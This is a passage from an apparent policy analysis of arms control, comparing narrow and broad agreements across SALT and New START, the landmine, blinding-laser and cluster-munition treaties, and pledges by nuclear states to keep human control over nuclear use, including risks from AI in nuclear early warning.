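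Both sides could still put more warheads on each missile by using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile aim its warheads at different targets. The talks had opened about a year late, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. According to *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested MIRVs during that delay, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, which would have left the Soviet Union free to catch up by testing. Neither side pressed the matter much further.

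The table shows roughly what the American missile force could do by the later 1970s, when the navy had finished fitting its Poseidon missiles.

| American missiles | Launchers | Targets per missile | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Older types | 664 | 1 | 664 |
| All | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

The number of launchers had not changed, but the force could hit about four times as many targets as it had launchers. A few years later, the Soviet Union also deployed missiles that could each hit several targets. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the agreement allowed both sides to modernise their missiles if the launchers stayed within certain dimensions. Soviet engineers replaced 308 heavy missiles with the SS-18, most versions of which carried eight or ten warheads. At ten each, that would be 3,080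 warheads in silos covered by the freeze.

The United States began deploying Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the freeze did not start their deployment. But it probably made MIRVs more attractive, because extra warheads were the obvious way to expand a missile force once governments could not add launchers. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs when the talks began.

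Senators who disliked the freeze's higher Soviet numbers made Congress's approval conditional on a demand that future limits be roughly equal. This restricted the negotiators of the next agreement, much as the Joint Chiefs' safeguards had restricted negotiators after 1963.

### From SALT II to the end of New START

The five-year Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a successor, and both governments said they would keep to it while talks continued. Their joint draft of November 1975, reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), already had an article limiting MIRVs and another on future negotiations. But by then the Americans had deployed hundreds of MIRVed missiles, and the negotiators were deciding how many each side could keep.

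| Agreement | Main limits for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; MIRVs on at most 1,200 missile launchers | Never took effect; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| START II (1993) | No MIRVs on land-based missiles | Never took effect |
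| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads | In force from 2011 to February 2026 |

SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to grow in number, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used that growth as an example of a shallow agreement. President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. START I was the first of these treaties to require large cuts in warheads. It came 19 years after the Interim Agreement, when Gorbachev was accepting intrusive inspections and the Cold War was ending.

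The promise to keep negotiating did not prevent long gaps in the talks. The two sides had repeated it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement and which stayed in force until 2002. They held no formal talks on strategic arms between June 1979 and June 1982. The Soviet delegation then left the talks in December 1983 and did not return until March 1985. Neither government faced legal consequences for these gaps.

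START II would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles, about 30 years after the Americans and Soviets failed to ban them. But when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it, which showed that limits on offensive weapons were still tied to limits on defensive ones, as in the 1972 bargain.

New START expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia discussed a new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits in the meantime, but President Trump turned him down. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. In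 August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. The American government had passed up a narrow arrangement with Russia in the hope of a broader one that included China, and ten months later it had neither. The broader one may still come, but a government that holds out for a wider agreement can end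 up with none when the missing party has little reason to join.

### Why warheads were harder to give up than gas

In both cases the United States took the first step easily because it gave up little that it still wanted, and the larger agreement had to wait for a Soviet leader who would accept inspections. The weapons the first agreements left unrestricted were very different, though. Gas was an old technology whose military value officers disputed, and the United States made none for most of the period between the treaties. By 1993 relatively few people in Washington had a reason to defend it.

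MIRVs were new in 1972, and the first agreement did nothing to stop both militaries from buying thousands of them as talks continued. After nineteen years of talks, START I made a large cut from the resulting peak, but it still allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. That is nearly three times as many as the United States would have had with one warhead on each launcher it was allowed in 1972.

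The harm from leaving something out of a narrow agreement therefore depends a lot on whether armies are about to buy it in large numbers. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not restrict targeting software or drones that attack vehicles, and in this respect both resemble MIRVs in 1972 more than mustard gas.

The chemical treaty also has no end date, so a government that wants to leave must withdraw openly and give its reasons. New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, after which its limits expired without either government having to act.

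## Weak rules that led to bans elsewhere: landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions

A landmine treaty could do a lot of good even if the largest armies stayed out, because more than 50 states had made anti-personnel mines at some point, according to a draft review for the Nairobi Summit (2004), a conference of the mine treaty's members. A nuclear test ban, by contrast, could not have been useful without the United States and the Soviet Union, which did most of the testing.

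In May 1996 the CCW adopted a mine rule so weak that the governments and campaigners who wanted a ban gave up on the forum. Nineteen months later they had a separate treaty banning the mines. A narrow agreement that visibly fails can therefore lead to a broader one, as long as those who wanted more can negotiate elsewhere.

### The mine protocols of 1980 and 1996

The CCW grew out of a 1970s campaign by Sweden, Mexico and other states outside the Cold War alliances to ban weapons such as napalm and landmines. The superpowers and their allies opposed most of these bans but feared bad publicity if they said so. British officials drafted mine restrictions that their own army could accept. One of them, David Hughes-Morgan, admitted in a 1977 internal paper that the aim was to appear helpful while making sure the talks achieved little.

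The mine protocol of 1980 restricted how armies used mines in wars between states, but set no limit on how many mines states could make, keep or sell. Many of the worst minefields of the following years were in countries with civil wars, such as Cambodia and Angola, where the protocol did not apply. The ICRC estimated that mines were killing or wounding about 24,000 people a year.

Governments met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 to strengthen the protocol, but they had too many proposals for the time available, according to United Nations (1996). When they finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996, nearly half of the 51 states taking part supported a total ban. But CCW decisions require consensus, so the states could agree only on what the most reluctant among them would accept.

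Much of the argument was about technology. Countries with sophisticated mines and countries with cheap ones each wanted to restrict the other kind. Global Policy Forum judged that the West won. Anti-personnel mines scattered outside marked areas would have to self-destruct within 30 days, with 90 percent reliability, and all anti-personnel mines would have to be detectable. China, Pakistan and Russia obtained a nine-year delay to bring their stocks up to the new standard.

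If an army scattered 10,000 mines of the new kind, up to 1,000 could still be live after a month. A further rule, on batteries that run down, should have left no more than about ten working after four months. The standard for scattered mines was fairly strict on paper. The larger gap was that armies could still make long-lived mines and lay them in marked, fenced fields, and no inspector would check that the fences were there.

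The American delegate called the new protocol an "important first step towards the elimination of such mines", according to a United Nations record of the closing session. Campaigners were much less pleased. Religion News Service (1996) reported that Ishmael Noko, head of the Lutheran World Federation, objected that the protocol placed "virtually no curbs" on production, transfer and use. The next review was five years away, so the campaign turned to persuading governments one at a time.

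### How supporters of a ban left the CCW

As the Geneva conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, write that the Canadians wanted to keep momentum from slackening. Both men worked for the ICRC and took part in the later negotiations. Fifty states attended the Ottawa meeting in October 1996 as full participants. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted.

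Austria wrote the first draft within weeks. To vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, a government had to support a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. If the voters could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. A government that opposed the ban could attend as an observer but could not block decisions. SIPRI notes that a parallel attempt in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, failed that year.

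The United States asked in Oslo for exceptions that would let it keep mines in Korea, anti-personnel mines packed with other weapons, and American mines stored in other countries. The other delegations refused. They also rejected another state's request to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". They agreed the text on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, so unlike the CTBT it gave no single state a veto over its entry into force. It took effect on 1 March 1999.

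Verification, which had held up the test ban for years, caused less trouble for the landmine ban. Some governments wanted elaborate checks, but the ICRC urged them not to let verification delay the basic prohibition, since states had largely obeyed earlier bans on particular weapons even without inspections. Governments settled for detailed reports and possible fact-finding missions. This was probably easier to accept than it would have been for nuclear weapons, because a country that hid a few thousand mines would gain very little.

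It is hard to say how much the weak protocol contributed to the ban. More than 40 states already supported a ban when the protocol was adopted, so they might have written one anyway. But the failure in Geneva gave them a reason to leave while they were all together, and a somewhat better protocol might have persuaded many to stay.

Unlike the partial test ban, which ended most fallout, the 1996 protocol brought little visible improvement, because mines already in the ground kept exploding and some of the largest producers had nine years to comply. A narrow rule seems to relieve pressure for a broader one only if it visibly reduces harm. If so, a narrow rule that works well may be more likely than one that works badly to prevent a broader rule, which is awkward for anyone who wants to reduce harm now. Two cases are far too few to establish this, though.

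For states that stayed outside the ban, the weak protocol may have discouraged further commitments. Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* argues against American membership and points out that American policy already met the country's obligations under the CCW. It reports that in tests of about 67,000 American "smart" mines, 99.99 percent destroyed themselves, a rate far above what the protocol required. A government that exceeds the weaker standard has a respectable reason to give for not accepting the stronger one.

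### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed legal

The Mine Ban Treaty was itself narrow. It forbids states to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, but does not cover anti-vehicle mines. It replaced the CCW mine protocol only for anti-personnel mines and only among the treaty's members, although *Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement* (Cottrell, 2009) treats it as a replacement for the protocol. Maslen and Herby noted at the time that the amended protocol was still the only international agreement specifically governing the use and transfer of anti-vehicle mines.

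Anti-personnel mines were hard to distinguish from anti-vehicle mines in a legal definition. The 1996 protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC feared that an army would claim some other primary purpose for a mine that plainly killed people. The Oslo negotiators left out "primarily", but exempted anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tampers with them. Several states argued that such a mine should count as anti-personnel if its device was so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off. The ICRC uses the same terms, presence, proximity and contact, in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

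States did not go on to agree on controls for anti-vehicle mines. From 2001 the United States and Denmark led an effort in the CCW to require that these mines be detectable and to limit how long they stayed active. Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that objected, and the review conference of November 2006 ended without a protocol. About 25 states, including the United States, then declared that they would voluntarily follow similar rules. Ireland tried and failed to revive the subject about ten years later.

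The anti-personnel ban is probably not to blame for this. The main opponents had never joined it, so it could hardly have made them complacent. Even many armies that had given up anti-personnel mines wanted to keep anti-vehicle mines, which stop tanks. Many campaigners then moved on to cluster munitions instead of anti-vehicle mines, which is weak evidence that the ban relieved pressure for further limits on mines. But cluster munitions were doing a lot of harm to civilians, and that is enough to explain the choice.

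The outcome still matters for autonomous weapons because the legal distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines has lasted almost thirty years, even though a bus can set off an anti-vehicle mine just as a tank can.

### A ban on blinding lasers before they spread

The 1995 Vienna session deadlocked over mines but adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. Sweden had raised the subject in the 1980s, and the United States dropped its opposition only in 1995. Few armies had much to give up, because nobody had deployed such weapons widely. China had begun to market a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the American army was developing one of its own. Maslen and Herby called the agreement "a basis for hope" that governments could act before a new weapon had injured large numbers of people.

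The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It left a good deal legal:

- States may still develop, make and store the banned weapons.
- Soldiers may use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, measure distances or guide bombs.
- They may attack cameras and gunsights with lasers, even if the beam happens to blind someone, though they must take feasible precautions.
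- The ban protects only "unenhanced vision", which includes ordinary glasses but not binoculars.

The parties have never widened the protocol's terms. The ban has nonetheless held, with no confirmed case of an army using a prohibited laser in battle. Armies have since spent heavily on lasers that burn through drones. Those lasers attack machines, and armies would have wanted them even without the protocol, so the spending does not show that the ban pushed armies toward a substitute.

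This protocol dealt with most of what people feared about laser weapons, and there was never much demand for a broader one, so it would be odd to call it a ceiling. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would leave many of the disputed uses legal. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They think the campaign relies too much on those earlier successes and is unlikely to win a binding instrument in the CCW.

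### Cluster munitions and the weaker protocol of 2011

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions do not explode on landing and later kill people much as landmines do. In 2006 Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. That November, at the same conference where they gave up on anti-vehicle mines, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions.

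Norway then copied the Canadian approach and invited willing states to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) describes the convention as inspired by the Mine Ban Treaty. Diplomats and campaigners had learned from the earlier treaty how to get a ban, although it had not committed anyone to banning another weapon. This is the best evidence from conventional arms control that procedures can carry over from one agreement to the next.

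The cluster munition treaty also exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. Some anti-tank shells meet this test, including ones whose submunitions use sensors to search for a vehicle as they fall. The negotiators were trying to stop indiscriminate harm, so for them better sensors were part of the solution. Someone who wanted a human to choose every target would have objected to letting sensors do it.

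Most of the world's cluster munitions belonged to states that stayed outside the treaty. Those states kept negotiating in the CCW, and by November 2011 they had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have stayed legal if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, or if no more than 1 percent of their submunitions failed to explode. Governments could have taken up to 12 years to comply. The United States said it would have had to stop using more than two million of its own cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions.

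Fifty states rejected the protocol in a joint statement that Costa Rica read out at the end of the conference. Most had joined or signed the 2008 treaty. They and the ICRC objected that governments had never before adopted a rule of humanitarian law weaker than an existing one on the same subject. They feared that the protocol would legitimise the use of cluster munitions, because a government that fired a newer type could say it was following international law, instead of having to defend using a weapon that more than a hundred states had rejected.

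These states refused a weak limit that might have become a ceiling on regulation, but their position was unusually secure because they already had a broad treaty and would keep it whatever happened in Geneva. Supporters of a general human control standard have no such treaty to fall back on. The refusal also left civilians without a limit that might have protected some of them in places where states outside the treaty used old cluster munitions.

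That loss was probably fairly small. If the protocol had taken effect in 2013, a 12-year delay would have let its parties use non-compliant weapons until 2025, including during the first three years of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody knows how many governments would have used the protocol as an excuse.

### Destroyed stockpiles and continued use

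The mine and cluster munition treaties have changed their members' behaviour a great deal, and that of the major military powers much less.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed by members | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, with 179 million submunitions |
| Casualties recorded in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 |
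| Use by members | Ukraine, in the current war | None confirmed |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

The landmine figures come mainly from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), both of which draw on the annual Landmine Monitor. The cluster munition figures come from Human Rights Watch (2025, 2026).

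Destroying stockpiles is the clearest achievement, because those mines can never be laid. Workers are also still clearing mines already in the ground. In 2025 they cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The number of states with land contaminated by these mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

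Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The 2025 total for mines and other remnants is less than a third of the 24,000 a year that the ICRC once estimated, but it counts only recorded cases. Several of the wars that filled the old minefields also ended. Just over half of the recorded casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty.

Non-members seem to have become more reluctant to use these weapons, at least for a time. Global Rift notes that even the major holdouts largely avoided anti-personnel mines for years. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, both outside the cluster munition treaty, after others allegedly used the weapons against them. But a state can protest against an enemy's weapons without limiting its own. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States,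 according to Handicap International (2026). From mid-2025 to mid-2026 Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions, and Human Rights Watch found evidence of production in nine countries.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's exit took effect last, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the security situation in their region. They had joined fairly late, Finland and Poland only in 2012.

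Some of the treaty's negotiators wanted to ban withdrawal, because a government would be most tempted to leave during a war, when the rule mattered most. They compromised on six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the six months end can't leave until the war is over. A speaker in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that the five states could leave legally because they were at peace.

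Ukraine could not leave in this way, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. It closely resembles the national security exception that the Oslo conference rejected in 1997. Such an exception might have kept all six states formally inside the treaty, but any other member could have used it too.

Critics of the treaties feel vindicated. Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues in its foreword that the problem is the reckless use of these weapons by Russia, China and North Korea, which never signed. The criticism has some merit, because a state that gives up a weapon while a hostile neighbour keeps it accepts a disadvantage, which starts to look serious once the neighbour invades another country. For the same reason, if the major military powers stayed out of a general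 human control standard, the states next to them would be the most likely to abandon it. Their disadvantage could also be greater, because armies may come to value autonomous weapons far more than mines.

But the landmine treaty has kept nearly all its members. Five of the 166 withdrew, and Lebanon joined as they were leaving, so the treaty now has 162 parties. The cluster munition treaty has lost only one member, although a review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledges that the treaty's growth has slowed.

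A weaker rule that included Russia probably would not have protected Russia's neighbours better either. Russia joined the amended CCW mine protocol in 2005, yet according to Global Rift, mines and unexploded weapons may now contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine.

That protocol still binds the five European states that left the Mine Ban Treaty. Campaigners rejected it as almost worthless, but it is now the main treaty limit on how these states' armies use anti-personnel mines. They may lay the mines again, but the mines must be detectable, and long-lived ones must stay inside marked and monitored areas. Maslen and Herby wrote in 1998 that states that kept using mines should treat the protocol as the "absolute minimum".

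## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use

When the nuclear-armed states promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, they gave up nothing comparable to the weapons that states had to destroy under the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, proposed an American pledge in mid-2021. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that defence officials thought it a strange promise because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks it slipped into American policy partly because those officials "had bigger fish to fry".

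This promise requires little of governments, but it could still lead to broader commitments. More governments might make it, and those that already have might extend it to warning systems or conventional weapons.

### Six versions of the promise

The table gives the main texts, most as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

| Text | What humans must control or take part in | Form |
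|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| REAIM summit document, Seoul, 2024 | The same actions as in the 2022 paper | Non-binding summit text |
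| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same sentence in each side's account of a meeting |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Statement of policy in a law |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | National report |

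The 2022 paper is broad because it covers "informing" decisions on nuclear use. An officer who tells the president that missiles are on the way informs such a decision, as does the analyst who drafts the options. Under the 2022 wording, humans should control and take part in both of those jobs if the jobs count as "critical", but governments have yet to define that term.

The 2022 paper was meant to cover more than AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that the 2022 text never mentions AI. Two years later, the Seoul summit applied the 2022 wording to military AI, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the result.

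The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress's defence act, by contrast, sets a policy that AI should not compromise, among other things, the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This covers the steps after a decision, such as sending the order to missile crews, but not the advice before it. A law usually outlasts the president who signs it, but this passage does not ban any particular system.

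The Trump administration's 2026 report dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", perhaps only to shorten the sentence. The 2022 wording required a human at each critical step. A government could more easily claim to have met the newer wording with a single human somewhere in the process.

China joined only after the promise had narrowed. Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, American officials hoped to agree with China to keep autonomy out of nuclear command. They failed, and Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States had already made the promise on its own, so it had no concession to offer in return. Chinese officials may even have valued the idea less because Americans proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Also in November 2023, the United States cut the nuclear pledge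 from its declaration on military AI because it feared the pledge would deter other states.

A year later China accepted the shorter Lima text. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, describes it as "much simpler, less expansive" than the American policy. He would not call it an agreement, but thinks getting China to publish the same sentence was a success. The narrower scope probably helped persuade China, though this is only an inference from the order of events.

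### What a pledge about the decision leaves open

Shanahan, a retired American general, explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning how to use them, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces after a decision. The Lima statement covers only decision-making, so software could do much of the work in the other four functions without violating it.

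AI could merge satellite and radar data into a single warning during monitoring. It could also help with planning by matching weapons to targets and ranking the options a president would see. Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president approves one large option and autonomous weapons already near the enemy strike their targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems of this kind. If it built them, the president would still have made the original decision.

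McGuire thinks the first decision to use nuclear weapons is the one that humans must make, because leaders would probably delegate many others once a nuclear war had begun. The 2022 posture review made a broader written commitment, which also covered decisions to end nuclear use.

Information also reaches leaders from outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on enemy troop movements, with no thought of nuclear weapons. If a colleague put that summary into a nuclear assessment, the president could rely on it without knowing that the analyst had used AI. Shanahan considers this indirect influence harder to deal with than automated launch, which governments can forbid fairly easily.

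Conventional attacks could also lead to nuclear use. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang describe planning software that recommends strikes on an enemy's conventional forces. Software trained on incomplete data might pick a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear weapons. An officer could approve the strike as a conventional one, and the enemy's leader could take it for the start of an attack on the country's nuclear forces and respond with nuclear weapons. Humans would have made both decisions, and neither side would have broken the Lima statement.

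The American military already uses AI for some of this work. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said advanced AI gave it "decision advantage". In March 2026 the current commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes both in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Between these statements, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into NC3. Both accounts could be right if the command analyses data outside its NC3 systems and passes on the results, which might still inform a decision on nuclear use.

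### A false alarm with a human in charge

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one fires several non-nuclear missiles at an airfield. The other side's warning software was trained on thousands of simulated surprise nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to use. It picked up patterns that are common in the simulations but mean little in practice, and it labels the launches a nuclear attack.

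A second program combines satellite and radar data. It takes the first program's output as one of its inputs, so it interprets some faint radar echoes as more missiles. The operators see two systems in agreement and pass on the warning. A planning tool then estimates that warheads will hit the country's missile silos in twelve minutes and ranks three responses, and the president chooses one of them.

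This would satisfy the Lima statement. It would arguably satisfy the broader 2022 paper too, because people took part at every important step, even though none of them could independently check the warning. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted his computers partly because they reported only a few missiles, and a real attack would probably have involved far more. Software that combined all the evidence into a single high-confidence assessment could have hidden the number of missiles from him.

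*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes measuring this danger with a method used to regulate nuclear power plants. Analysts start with one error, such as false threat data, and estimate the chance that each safeguard will fail to stop it. Multiplying those chances by the error's frequency gives the yearly risk of an accidental launch. The numbers below are invented.

| | Independent checks | Checks that rely on the same software |
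|---|---|---|
| False warnings a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that other sensors fail to correct one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that operators then pass it on | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance that the leader then orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly risk of an accidental launch | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4,000 |

Both columns have a human in the loop, but the risk in the second is 2,500 times higher. Operators are more likely to pass on a false warning when the data they would check it against come from the same program. A leader is more likely to act when everyone in the room seems sure.

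Saltini and Pan suggest that governments could agree to keep the risk below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Without such a limit, they think human-in-the-loop pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety". That seems too harsh, because a pledge at least rules out systems with no human check. Their proposal would also be hard to carry out. Nobody has good data on how leaders behave when they believe a nuclear attack has begun, and governments would have to reveal closely guarded details before anyone else could check the calculation. Saltini and Pan accept that measuring the risk with confidence may prove impossible, but think that finding this out would be useful.

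### Could AI make nuclear accidents less likely?

AI might also prevent some false alarms. McGuire says people who take the pledge to mean no AI in NC3 are "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be very useful in early warning. Vaddi argues that faster detection could give a president a few more minutes to decide, including time to wait and see whether an attack was real. Shanahan agrees that AI could make warning more consistent and help verify arms control agreements. But he expects the dangers to outweigh these benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces people's role in them.

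In the example above, if new software cut false warnings from one a year to one a century and the checks stayed independent, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. If the same software made the checks depend on each other, the yearly risk would be 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the risk with the older, less accurate system and independent checks.

Rare errors may also be harder to recognise, because operators who had never seen a false alarm might believe the first one. If false alarms happened every year, they would learn to doubt the system. An enemy who tampered with the training data might choose when the error appeared, so a good record in peacetime would be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a crisis.

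AI in NC3 could therefore raise or lower the risk of accidental war, depending partly on whether people keep independent ways to check it. Klare and Liang propose separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. That person could still be wrong, but would have a clear chance to notice something odd. Militaries could still use AI for early warning, so this separation seems a more practical way to extend the pledge than a complete ban on AI in NC3.

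### More states make the promise

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Position on human control of nuclear weapons | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pledged in 2022 and restated in 2026 | Against |
| Britain | Pledged in 2022 | Against |
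| France | Pledged in 2022 and recalled in 2026 | Against |
| China | Joined the Lima statement in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | Told the 2026 NPT conference that humans play "a decisive role" | Against |
| India | Said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and endorsed the Seoul text | Abstained |
| Israel | No statement listed | Against |
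| North Korea | No statement listed | Against |

Pakistan provides the clearest sign that one pledge can encourage another. In a submission to the UN, it noted that some states had publicly committed to meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to do the same. But Pakistan may have held this view already, so the earlier pledges may not have changed its policy.

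Russia's wording is weaker, because a "decisive role" for humans might leave room for a good deal of automation. Russia still has Perimeter, a Cold War system designed to ensure that its forces could strike back if an attack killed its leaders. In a separate submission on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

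The American pledge has survived a change of president. Before the NPT Review Conference of 2026, the Trump administration again promised to keep a human in the loop, even though it opposed new international rules on military AI. This is another reason not to set the pledge's value at zero in the threshold formula. Repeating the pledge was fairly easy, though, because the administration had shown no wish to automate nuclear decisions.

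### Resolution 80/23 and the states that voted no

On 1 December 2025, most UN members backed General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), whose drafting Mexico had led. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and of the British and French pledge, and urged other states to make similar declarations. It tried to widen that promise by demanding human control and oversight over NC3 systems as a whole, not just over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

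The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into effect and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. States could report on their progress voluntarily and withhold information for national security reasons. The resolution was not binding and did not ban AI from NC3.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and six voted against. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

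After the committee stage in October, France explained the vote for itself, Britain and the United States. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their 2022 pledge. According to an analysis by the Singapore research school RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. China abstained for similar reasons to the other nuclear states. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, as well as differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose.

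The Western objection has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought the drafters should have said more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt's delegate was less sympathetic, saying that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win wider support and that the nuclear states had still rejected it.

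The three governments had already promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. That promise covers much of what the Assembly asked for, so the resolution's lack of praise for AI may not have been their only reason to vote no. The resolution would have given other states a standard for judging the three governments' nuclear systems and a regular forum for asking about them. RSIS sees the votes as an attempt to keep such expectations from forming.

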